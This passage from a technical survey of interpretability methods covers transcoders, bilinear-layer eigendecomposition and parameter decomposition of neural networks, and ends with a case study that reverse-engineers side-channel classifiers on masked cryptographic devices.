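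`f_i × Σ (d_i · e_m) × (u_c · d_m)`, summed over the active features m of layer 2

where u_c is row c of U. Unlike a transformer's direct connections, this sum depends on which intermediate features are active, and so on the image. A plain MLP does offer one convenience. The encoder vectors for the first layer have one entry per pixel, so an analyst can display them as images.

Transcoder errors also spread differently in a plain MLP than in a transformer. If a researcher replaces a transformer's MLP block with a transcoder, the residual stream still carries the exact outputs of earlier components. In a plain MLP, the transcoder's output is the next layer's entire input, so all later computation depends on the approximation.

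Transcoders also seem to give clearer features than SAEs. Anthropic's 2024 notes were inconclusive about which were better, but *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, trained transcoders and SAEs on the same models and data and found the transcoder features significantly more interpretable. The paper also proposes skip transcoders, which add a direct linear map from input to output and had lower reconstruction error with no loss of interpretability. An analyst could add this linear map to a transcoder for a plain MLP, even though the network itself has no skip connection.

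*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. A plain MLP has no direct connection from layer 1 to layer 3, so a layer 1 feature that contributed directly to layer 3 would misdescribe the network.

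Even in a transformer, these longer connections can misrepresent how a network works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small network that computes logical functions in a known way. The cross-layer transcoder matched the network's behaviour, but it replaced a computation that passed through several layers in sequence with a sum of single-step computations. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this because a single step can use fewer active features.

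### A transcoder that memorises its data

Transcoders trained on a single layer can also learn the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) explains why this risk is greater for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE describes what the activations contain, so any understandable set of features that reproduces them is a valid description. A transcoder is supposed to describe a computation, but two different computations can give the same output on all the training data and different outputs on new inputs.

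His example is a network that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate:

`y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(-x_i)`

A transcoder was trained on a plain MLP with one hidden layer and two neurons per coordinate. In the training data, each coordinate is usually zero and otherwise a random number between -1 and 1. The transcoder recovers the two neurons for each coordinate almost exactly.

Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical copies of one point, p, which has 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an additional feature of the form

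`p × ReLU(λ p · x - b)`

This feature detects p and outputs the correct answer for it. The original network processes p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network did not. The features for the first three coordinates have also changed and are no longer active on p.

Memorising p reduces the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three. A simplified example of the drawback has λ = 10 and b = 29. The positive feature for the first coordinate computes ReLU(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2), and the other two have similar formulas.

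| First three coordinates of x | Output of the network | Output of the transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1), the repeated point | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25, 0) |

The transcoder is correct on the repeated point, on inputs where one of the three coordinates is positive and the other two are zero, and on inputs where all three are zero, which is most inputs if activity is sparse. It is badly wrong on the third input, which is close to p, but its average error could still be low.

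In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the product of the share of repeated data and the strength of the sparsity penalty, so it required both. The digit dictionaries that were about as large as their dataset may be a related case, since they had room for a feature for almost every image.

He proposes comparing Jacobians to detect and reduce the problem. For one ReLU layer with input weights w_i and output weights v_i, the Jacobian at a given input is

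`J = Σ v_i w_iᵀ`, summed over the active neurons

Reordering or rescaling the neurons leaves J unchanged. In the example above, the network's Jacobian at p, restricted to the first three coordinates, is the identity matrix, because each output depends only on the corresponding input. All nine entries of the transcoder's Jacobian at p are 10, as if each output depended equally on all three inputs.

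Adding a penalty of ||J_MLP - J_TC||² to the training loss removed the memorised feature almost entirely, but some other features remained slightly distorted. Computing the full Jacobian for a large model would take a lot of computation, so Olah estimates the penalty by multiplying both matrices by random vectors. The exact calculation is practical in a small plain MLP, since the Jacobian of the digit classifier's second layer has only 100 × 200 entries.

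Olah warns that a transcoder may learn to match the Jacobian without matching the mechanism, by using features with large weights that are barely active. He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable if the network uses superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will include small terms for those things, which a good explanation should ignore.

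### A test with known features

To test whether a dictionary recovers a real network's features, researchers need to know what those features are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model for this purpose. It has five layers, a residual stream of width 256, and a training set of simple children's stories. Each MLP block computes

`MLP(x) = V TopK(ReLU(W x))`

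where TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In the main model, each block has 8,192 neurons and K is 8, so every output is a sum of at most eight columns of V.

Most neurons in this model have one clear meaning. The researchers asked a language model to describe each of 100 random neurons from the text that activated it most, then to use the description to predict which new examples would activate the neuron. The accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. Neurons from a matching ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per block scored 0.667, so extra width alone doesn't explain the result.

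They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. Both dictionaries had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, so either could in principle have reproduced the block's neurons exactly. For each dictionary, they matched every column of V with the most similar decoder vector and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Measure | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, as a share of the total | 0.01 | 0.038 |
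| Average similarity to the true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Same measure with four active features | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| Same measure with the activity limit applied to a whole batch | 0.701 | 0.411 |

The transcoder did better in every configuration, including those in which its activation rule differed from the block's. The SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, which appeared to make its task easier, but it can reach a low error with directions that the block doesn't use. The transcoder also has to predict when each vector appears, which rules out many of those directions.

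The transcoder still falls well short of recovering the neurons. Its cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the SAE's 0.465 to about 62 degrees. For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have an average cosine of about 0.24. The transcoder's features therefore match the neurons much less closely than one would expect from its 1 percent error.

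Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study superposition. They trained an ordinary ReLU MLP with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the sparse block's outputs, with an error of 0.078. This copy is a plain MLP, although its inputs come from inside a transformer. About 20 neurons of the copy accounted for 80 percent of the activity associated with each original neuron, while about 150 original neurons accounted for 80 percent of the activity associated with each neuron of the copy. One neuron in the copy combined features for body parts, verbs after "they", words that follow "together", and expressions of time.

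The weights showed the same mixing. A weighted average of the original neurons' weight vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the corresponding vector in the copy, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the matching. This supports the idea that compressing many sparse features into fewer neurons makes neurons polysemantic.

However, the comparison between the SAE and the transcoder used the sparse block, in which each feature already has its own neuron. Typical plain MLPs are more like the compressed copy, where recovering the original features should be much harder.

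### Transcoder features that are single neurons

Reproducing the neurons counts as success for a transcoder trained on the sparse model, but in an ordinary network it suggests that the transcoder may be unnecessary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the input and output weights of every neuron in the block. They called a feature a neuron feature if both vectors had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding weights of the same neuron.

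These models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two functions of the input and can be positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two possible features, one for each sign.

In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up from 5.9 percent of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1 percent in the largest. Their share of the dictionary was higher in larger models because those models have more neurons and the dictionaries stayed the same size. Neuron features accounted for 57.9 to 82.8 percent of all feature activations because they activate more than ten times as often as other features. In the early layers of two models examined closely, they were almost absent.

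Neuron features also matched the network's computation better than the other features on Olah's Jacobian test. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP block was about 0.3. It was the same with only the neuron features and about 0.05 with only the other features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders on that layer that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both.

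| Features in the dictionary | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78 percent |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74 percent |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67 percent |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62 percent |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48 percent |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features. The largest dictionary had about as many stable features as the block has neuron directions (20,480, counting both signs). The other features often stayed close to their random starting weights, which are a form of random baseline. In the main training setup, their encoder vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values, compared with close to zero for neuron features. With a second activation rule, however, most of the features in use moved far from their starting weights.

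*sparse mlp distillation* trained a wide, sparse MLP to imitate a transformer's MLP block and found that some of the sparse MLP's units copied individual neurons in the block. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that neurons can describe a language model's computations as sparsely as SAE features can.

The case against transcoders is incomplete. In the largest dictionary, just over half the stable features were not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say they did not characterise the stable non-neuron features in the transcoders with the second activation rule. The share of neuron features also depends on the similarity threshold and the training method.

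Transcoders also found concepts that no single neuron represents. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of the phrases with transcoder features and almost none with neurons. The colour red activated three polysemantic neurons in the model, while the transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such features.

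Which description is better depends on the measure. One method keeps only the most active neurons in each block and trains a linear map to correct the output. Substituting this into the model changed its predictions less than substituting a transcoder did, although the transcoder reconstructed the block's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder reproduces apparently has little effect on the model's behaviour.

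A plain ReLU layer, h_l = ReLU(W_l h_(l-1) + b_l), is already a transcoder of this kind without further training. It has one feature per neuron, with the rows of W_l as encoder vectors and the coordinate axes as decoder vectors. This transcoder reproduces the layer perfectly, and its only defects are that too many features may be active and that each may have several meanings. A learned dictionary is worth using only if it reduces these defects without changing the mechanism.

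For language models, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend comparing any dictionary with roughly the 64 most active neurons. Anthropic's digit classifiers had at most 64 neurons per layer, so keeping 64 would keep the whole layer. A comparison would need a much stricter limit, and the neurons it kept would be ones the team had found inscrutable.

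## Explanations taken from the weights

A dictionary learns its features from activations, so its results depend on the data, and a transcoder can match a layer's outputs through a different computation. Two other approaches start from the weights. Researchers developed both mainly on small feed-forward networks and then applied them to transformers, whereas the logit lens went from transformers to feed-forward networks. One approach replaces the activation function with a product, so that the layer can be decomposed with linear algebra. The other leaves the network unchanged and splits its weights into a sum of simpler parts.

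### Bilinear layers

A ReLU layer is hard to read from its weights because the input determines which neurons are active. In 2023 Lee Sharkey suggested bilinear layers as an alternative. A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, W and V, and multiplies their outputs neuron by neuron:

`g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)`

where ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. If w_a and v_a are the rows of W and V for neuron a, its activation is

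`(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀ (w_a v_aᵀ) x`

which is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The readout matrix U adds up the neurons, so each class's logit is a weighted sum of the same kind:

`logit(c) = xᵀ Q_c x`

`Q_c = ½ Σ U_ca (w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ)`, summed over the neurons a

Averaging each matrix with its transpose makes Q_c symmetric. It leaves the logit unchanged, because x_i x_j and x_j x_i are the same number. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors q_i of length one at right angles to each other, which gives

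`logit(c) = Σ λ_i (q_i · x)²`

The logit is now a sum of terms that don't interact. Each eigenvector is a pattern to compare with the input, and the sign of its eigenvalue determines whether a match counts for or against the class.

The smallest example is a single neuron that computes x_1 x_2. Here w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), and Q has ½ in its two off-diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue ½ and (1, -1)/√2 with eigenvalue -½, so

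`x_1 x_2 = ((x_1 + x_2)² - (x_1 - x_2)²)/4`

For the input (3, 2), this gives (25 - 1)/4 = 6. A ReLU layer in a modular addition network can only approximate these squares, but a bilinear layer computes them exactly.

The formula holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. It also avoids the problem that made the logit lens arbitrary in a plain MLP. Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms in Q_c, and multiplying a row of W by 5 while dividing the same row of V by 5 does not change Q_c.

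One restriction is that a bilinear layer without biases can only represent pairs of inputs. Doubling every input quadruples every logit, and x and -x get the same logits. Adding biases restores the missing terms:

`(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c`

An analyst can handle all three parts with the same method by appending a constant 1 to x.

### Eigenvectors of digit and clothing classifiers

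In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained networks on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Each network had an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and a readout matrix. Multiplying an eigenvector by the transposed embedding matrix gives an image with one weight per pixel.

Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, each at a different position, and the next two detect the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors respond to signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors detect local edges, for example at the gap between trouser legs.

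Anthropic's dictionaries for ReLU digit classifiers contained templates of whole digits and no strokes. Some bilinear eigenvectors also resemble whole digits, but many pick out a stroke. The two studies used different architectures and different methods of analysis, so comparing them can't show which caused the difference.

A few eigenvectors are enough to classify digits. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only the ten largest eigenvalues per digit, counting both signs, in a network of width 300. This removed 290 of every 300 terms but lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. The top eigenvectors are also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between networks of the same size.

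The decomposition can explain individual decisions, including mistakes. A badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network chose correctly because the negative eigenvectors counted least against 5. The network misclassified one 2 as a 7 because the image's straight top stroke and slanted stem matched the leading pattern for 7 better than the curved patterns for 2.

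Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors matter by building images that should fool the network when added to its input. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one of them could activate several. They therefore took a set of ten eigenvectors and computed an image that has a dot product of 1 with the chosen one and 0 with the other nine. Adding such images for the digit 3 lowered accuracy and raised the share of digits misread as 3 by more than adding the same images with their pixels shuffled. Building the images took no training and no runs of the network.

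They also tested the method on a problem with a known answer, a public challenge by Stephen Casper to work out how a binary MNIST classifier assigned its labels. The label was "True" for images similar to a particular picture of a 1 or to its negative, and "False" for the rest. Earlier solvers had combined several methods and needed the original dataset and a hint. A bilinear network trained on the same task had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target picture. The task is close to the best case for the method, because a squared dot product is large whether an image matches the picture or its negative. The method does not work on the ReLU network that Casper had set as the challenge.

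### Training noise and readable weights

Two networks of equal accuracy can have very different eigenvectors. Without regularisation, the top eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image. These pixels are rarely active, so the large weights are a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images removed these weights and made the eigenvectors look more like digits, but dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not have this effect.

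In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues added noise to the input of every layer, which raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 percent. Adding weight decay as well gave the cleanest images but lowered accuracy to about its original level.

The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear. The later paper's main text says that more noise leaves fewer of them, but the measurements in its appendix show that noise on the images increases their number, while weight decay reduces it.

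Even clean eigenvectors can be misleading when read one at a time. For the digit 1, the three images that most strongly activated the first positive eigenvector were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect a negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines to cancel this activation. Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to each other, which may combine unrelated patterns in one eigenvector. Pearce and colleagues suggest that if each MNIST digit occupied only one quarter of the image, a single eigenvector would probably contain patterns for all four quarters.

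### Depth and language models

With two bilinear layers, the analyst uses each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first and decomposes again, which produces a tree. At width 300, each digit has 300 second-layer eigenvectors, each with 300 first-layer eigenvectors, for a total of 90,000. A third layer would raise this to 27 million. In the two-layer MNIST network, most digits had only one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer, so most of the tree could be ignored. Pearce and colleagues still think the full tree is unlikely to be useful for realistic models.

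The later study analysed single MLP blocks in transformers, using SAE features as inputs and outputs. In one example, from a six-layer model trained on children's stories, an output feature raises the probability of words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation. It activates when input features for negation and negative sentiment occur together, and neither has much effect alone.

The feature's matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, -0.66, much like the matrix for x_1 x_2. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding the negation feature makes one contribution larger than the other. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand. Activations computed from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activations overall, and 0.76 where the feature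 was active.

Across three models with up to 335 million parameters, most output features had a correlation above 0.75 with a two-eigenvector approximation. The correlation depends heavily on the SAE. Training one SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. In a digit classifier, the rows of U supply the output directions, so the whole explanation comes from the weights, whereas in a deep model the directions come from an SAE, so the explanation also depends on data.

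### The cost of changing the architecture

The main objection to bilinear layers is that the eigenvectors of a bilinear network trained in place of an existing ReLU classifier don't explain the ReLU classifier itself.

New models can at least adopt bilinear layers with little drop in performance. On the children's stories, a bilinear transformer reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated layer that many current language models use. SwiGLU needed 6 percent less data to match the bilinear loss. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, at 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

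Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model. SwiGLU passes one of its two products through

`Swish_β(x) = x × sigmoid(βx)`

At β = 0 this is x/2, so the layer becomes bilinear. They reduced β to zero over 120 million tokens of training in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, then trained it for 280 million more. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the conversion.

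A small difference in loss doesn't guarantee that the converted model computes its answers the same way as the original, so the proxy fidelity problem remains. The conversion also doesn't work on a plain ReLU network. A ReLU layer has one weight matrix before its activation function, whereas a SwiGLU layer has two, so removing the ReLUs would leave a purely linear network.

### Splitting the weights into parts

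Parameter decomposition needs no change to the network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, list all the weights of a trained network as one long vector θ and look for components P_1, ..., P_C of the same length that meet three requirements:

1. The components add up to θ.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible to process any one input.
3. Each component is as simple as possible, which means that it involves few layers and that its matrices have low rank.

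The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can output. A list of individual neurons would meet the first requirement, but it would be long, and many of the neurons would have several unrelated meanings.

The reason for the second requirement is that a network rarely uses everything it has learned at once. If some weights store the fact that the sky is blue, deleting them should not change the output when the input is about something else.

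Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was published in January 2025. Each training step first runs the original network on a batch of inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for the output. It then adds up the most important components only, k of them per input on average, and runs the network with the resulting weights. Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

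`faithfulness = mean squared difference between θ and Σ P_c`

`minimality = difference between the outputs of the original and the reduced network`

`simplicity = Σ |s|^p`, summed over the singular values s of the active components' matrices

A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. When p is below 1, the last loss pushes small singular values towards zero, so it approximates a penalty on rank.

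### Two networks with known parts

The first test was the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which has no skip connections:

`x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b)`

The network uses a matrix W to compress five inputs into two dimensions, then reconstructs them. The inputs are sparse, so usually only one or two of the five are active. If only input 3 is active, Wx is a multiple of the third column of W, because the other columns are multiplied by zero. The natural components are therefore the five columns. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, can't produce all five because it gives a 2-by-5 matrix at most two components.

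Braun and colleagues recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly, but the components were about 10 percent too short. They suspect that the simplicity loss, which penalises large singular values, works against the minimality loss. The five-input network also needed a special adjustment to the training.

The second network was a residual MLP with 100 inputs, a stream of width 1,000 and one block of only 50 ReLU neurons. It learned to compute

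`y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i)`

for each input i. The skip connection can supply x_i, but the block has to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each function therefore uses several neurons, and each neuron serves several functions.

The decomposition found a component for each function, and each component used the same neurons that the original network used for that function. The researchers tested this by deleting a random half of the components. The output changed little if the components for the active inputs remained, and a lot if they were deleted. Some components also helped compute a second function. This happened more often in a network with two blocks of 25 neurons, where each component had to span both blocks.

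The method was impractical for larger networks because every component is as long as θ. Splitting the digit classifier with 177,800 weights into 100 components would take 17.8 million numbers. The results also depended on extensive tuning, especially of k, whose best value an analyst of a real network would not know in advance.

### Random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems in June 2025 by splitting each weight matrix separately into parts of rank one:

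`W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ`

Part c measures how strongly the layer's input points along v_c, then adds that multiple of u_c to the output. The digit classifier's second layer has 20,000 weights, but each part takes only 300 numbers to specify. The number of parts can exceed the rank of W, which is necessary for finding five columns in a two-dimensional space.

Their replacement for k is a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1. A very small neural network for each part predicts it from v_c · h, where h is the layer's input. At each step, training multiplies part c by a random mask:

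`m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c) × r`, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

A part with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount, and the network must still give its original output. Two further losses keep the sum of the parts close to W and push the importances towards zero.

Random masks are a stricter test than deleting all the unimportant parts together. Suppose two parts add 3 and -3 to the same neuron. Deleting both changes nothing, so a method that checked only this case would classify both as unimportant. Random masks of 0.9 and 0.2 change their contributions to 2.7 and -0.6, which leaves an error of 2.1, so neither part can be removed independently.

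The same mechanism discourages splitting one operation into many narrow parts. If ten parts each handled a tenth of the inputs, only one would have high importance on any given input, and the other nine would still be partly active at random and distort the output.

The table compares the two methods on the compression networks. Direction is the average cosine similarity between each true column of W and the closest learned part, and size is the ratio of their lengths. The last two networks have an extra identity matrix between the compression and the reconstruction.

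| Network | Attribution-based: direction | Attribution-based: size | Stochastic: direction | Stochastic: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions, identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions, identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The stochastic parts keep their full size because the penalty applies to their importance, not their weights. In the identity matrix test of splitting, a transcoder could use more and more specialised features, but the stochastic method used exactly two parts for the two-dimensional identity and left the spare ones near zero.

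On the residual MLP with 50 neurons, Bushnaq and colleagues again found 100 parts in the block's input matrix, one per function. In the output matrix, they found 50 parts that were all important on almost every input, which they interpret as a single component of rank 50. The attribution-based method had split the same matrix into 100 components, one per function, and they now think this was a mistake caused by a badly chosen k.

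They say they were originally unsure which answer was right for the output matrix. The input matrix therefore tested the method against an expected answer, but the evidence for the new answer on the output matrix is mostly that the new method fits the network more closely. The answer can also change with the strength of the importance penalty. If the penalty is too strong, the output matrix splits into about 100 parts, as it did before.

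The method also worked on residual MLPs with two blocks, and with three blocks of 17 neurons each that compute 102 functions. Results for these deeper networks varied with the random seed, and in the two-block network the parts were slightly too strong for unknown reasons. Each part belongs to one matrix, so a function spread over three blocks appears as three parts. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped these parts using their knowledge of the task, which an analyst of an unfamiliar network would not have.

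The method doesn't require a skip connection, so it could be applied to a plain ReLU classifier, though these experiments did not include one. The parts of the classifier's first layer would be easy to display, since v_c has one entry per pixel. Unlike the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer, the parts would depend on the data used in training, because the importances describe which weights the network needs on those inputs.

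### Attention layers and a whole language model

The first extension to transformers required a different importance function. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If both occurrences of "bank" have the same vector, a function that processes each position separately must give them the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer to the importance function so that it could use the other positions.

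The test model was a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. It had to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and repeat the token that had followed it. In the known solution, the position after the special token first records which token preceded it, and the final position then looks up that record.

The decomposition recovered both steps, using a single part in five of the six query, key and value matrices. The sixth matrix, which carries the identity of the token to repeat, used 11 parts because it has to distinguish 128 tokens. The decomposed network reproduced the output almost exactly, but its first-layer attention differed noticeably from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.385.

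Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Removing the directions of one or two parts from the first MLP block made the model much less likely to name the right sport in one sentence and hardly affected the other. With so little data, most parts are unneeded, and training could use them to build a new circuit instead of describing the old one. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at each step. They describe their evaluation as qualitative and specific to these tasks.

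Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split all 24 matrices other than the embedding and unembedding into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and on average 205 were important at each position in the text.

Their main change, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition, is to choose some of the masks by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible, since random masks rarely hit the worst combination. They also penalised parts for being important too often, because a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated operations. In some runs, a part did one job when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

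The table shows the loss on new text with different masks. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 percent |
| All parts fully active | 2.72 | 82.4 percent |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9 percent |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4 percent |
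| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 percent |

The decomposition was only partly robust to damaging masks. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst mask, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output no longer resembled the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, so it is unclear how robust a good decomposition should be.

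The parts gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, for the same number of active units. That advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's output, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives other than the one used in training. When the number of available parts rose eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew with dictionary size.

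In attention layers, the parts didn't correspond to individual heads. Splitting the query and key matrices into parts makes every attention score a sum over pairs of parts. In the second layer, one pair made several heads attend to the previous few tokens. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query parts made little difference. A circuit analysis that treats each head as a unit would split this operation among those heads.

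Scale and tuning remain obstacles. The largest fully decomposed model has 67 million parameters, while transcoders are publicly available for models with up to 27 billion. The researcher must also set the relative weights of the adversarial method's five losses. Bushnaq and colleagues developed an automatic way to group parts into larger components but rarely used it, because most individual parts were already interpretable.

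## Two cases outside the toy setting

Researchers designed the equality, XOR and modular addition tasks to be easy to study, with clean inputs and known rules. Two other projects tried to explain networks that are harder to study. One used plain MLPs that classify noisy electrical measurements, and the other used a stack of MLP blocks from a language model.

### Plain MLPs on noisy measurements

A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing. Laboratories that certify secure hardware record these signals while a device encrypts data, and train a network to infer an internal value from each recording, called a trace. If the network succeeds, the device leaks information. But the laboratory still doesn't know which part of the signal the network used, so it can't tell the manufacturer what to fix.

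Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025), in *It's Not Just a Phase*, tried to answer that question by reverse engineering the networks. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, published a later version the same year as *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*. The February version covers three public datasets, all from devices that protect themselves by masking. A masked device splits each sensitive byte x into two shares,

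`x = s_1 ⊕ s_2`

where ⊕ is XOR applied bit by bit and one share is a fresh random byte. Neither share alone carries any information about x, so the network has to detect signs of both and combine them.

Masking also rules out the usual way of choosing inputs for activation patching. In the equality task, a researcher could change one object and leave the other three alone. The equivalent here would be two traces with the same s_1 and different s_2, but Karayalçin and colleagues could not pick such pairs because they did not assume that they knew the random bytes. They could not edit a trace by hand either, because each has 2,000 or 15,000 noisy samples and they did not know in advance which samples depended on which share. They studied averages over many traces because even a useful network may be barely more accurate than guessing on a single trace.

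### From training jumps to a grid

On the CHES_CTF dataset, the network had four layers of 40 ReLU neurons and predicted the Hamming weight of x, the number of ones among its eight bits. Karayalçin and colleagues tracked how much information the outputs gave about the label during training. The measure was flat at first, rose between epochs 15 and 40, flattened again, and rose between epochs 70 and 85 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Networks that learn modular addition also improve suddenly after a plateau, and the researchers treated each rise as a sign that the network had learned something new.

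They then averaged the logits for each class after each jump. After the first jump, the network could distinguish high weights from low ones, and after the second it could also distinguish even weights from odd ones.

They looked for these distinctions in the first hidden layer by computing its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and plotting the traces on two of them. After the first jump, traces with high weights lay along one diagonal and traces with low weights along the other. After the second, even and odd weights alternated in a grid, with about nine steps for the nine possible weights.

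Arithmetic explains both patterns if the two directions hold the Hamming weights of the two shares. Call these weights a and b. Averaged over all pairs of bytes with those weights, the weight of x is

`4 - (a - 4)(b - 4)/4`

The diagonals appear because x tends to have few ones when both shares have many or both have few, and many ones when one share has many and the other few. The even-odd pattern follows from an exact rule. If the shares have weights a and b, the weight of x is a + b minus twice the number of positions where both shares have a 1. Weights of 3 and 4, for example, always give an odd result. Using this rule requires telling neighbouring values of a and b apart, which takes a more precise reading of the signal than separating high from low.

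The researchers tested the explanation by fixing one principal component at a value near a corner of the grid and running the remaining layers. If that value represents a share of weight 0, the output should become the weight of the other share, since XOR with a zero byte changes nothing. If it represents a weight of 8, the output should become 8 minus the other share's weight. The fixed value replaces the source run used in an ordinary swap, and the principal components determine where to intervene, which the structure of a plain MLP does not otherwise specify.

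The outputs came to depend mainly on the component still free to vary. The share values the researchers inferred from these outputs also matched the recorded signal at distinct moments, as expected if each came from a real operation of the device. This is good evidence that later layers use the two directions, but the test is less clean than the equality swaps. The researchers chose the fixed value, -20, by hand because it gave the clearest separation. Real traces should also seldom put the network in that state, since only one byte in 256 has a weight of 0.

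### The other two datasets

| Dataset | Network | Jumps in training | Pattern in the principal components | Result of fixing a component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
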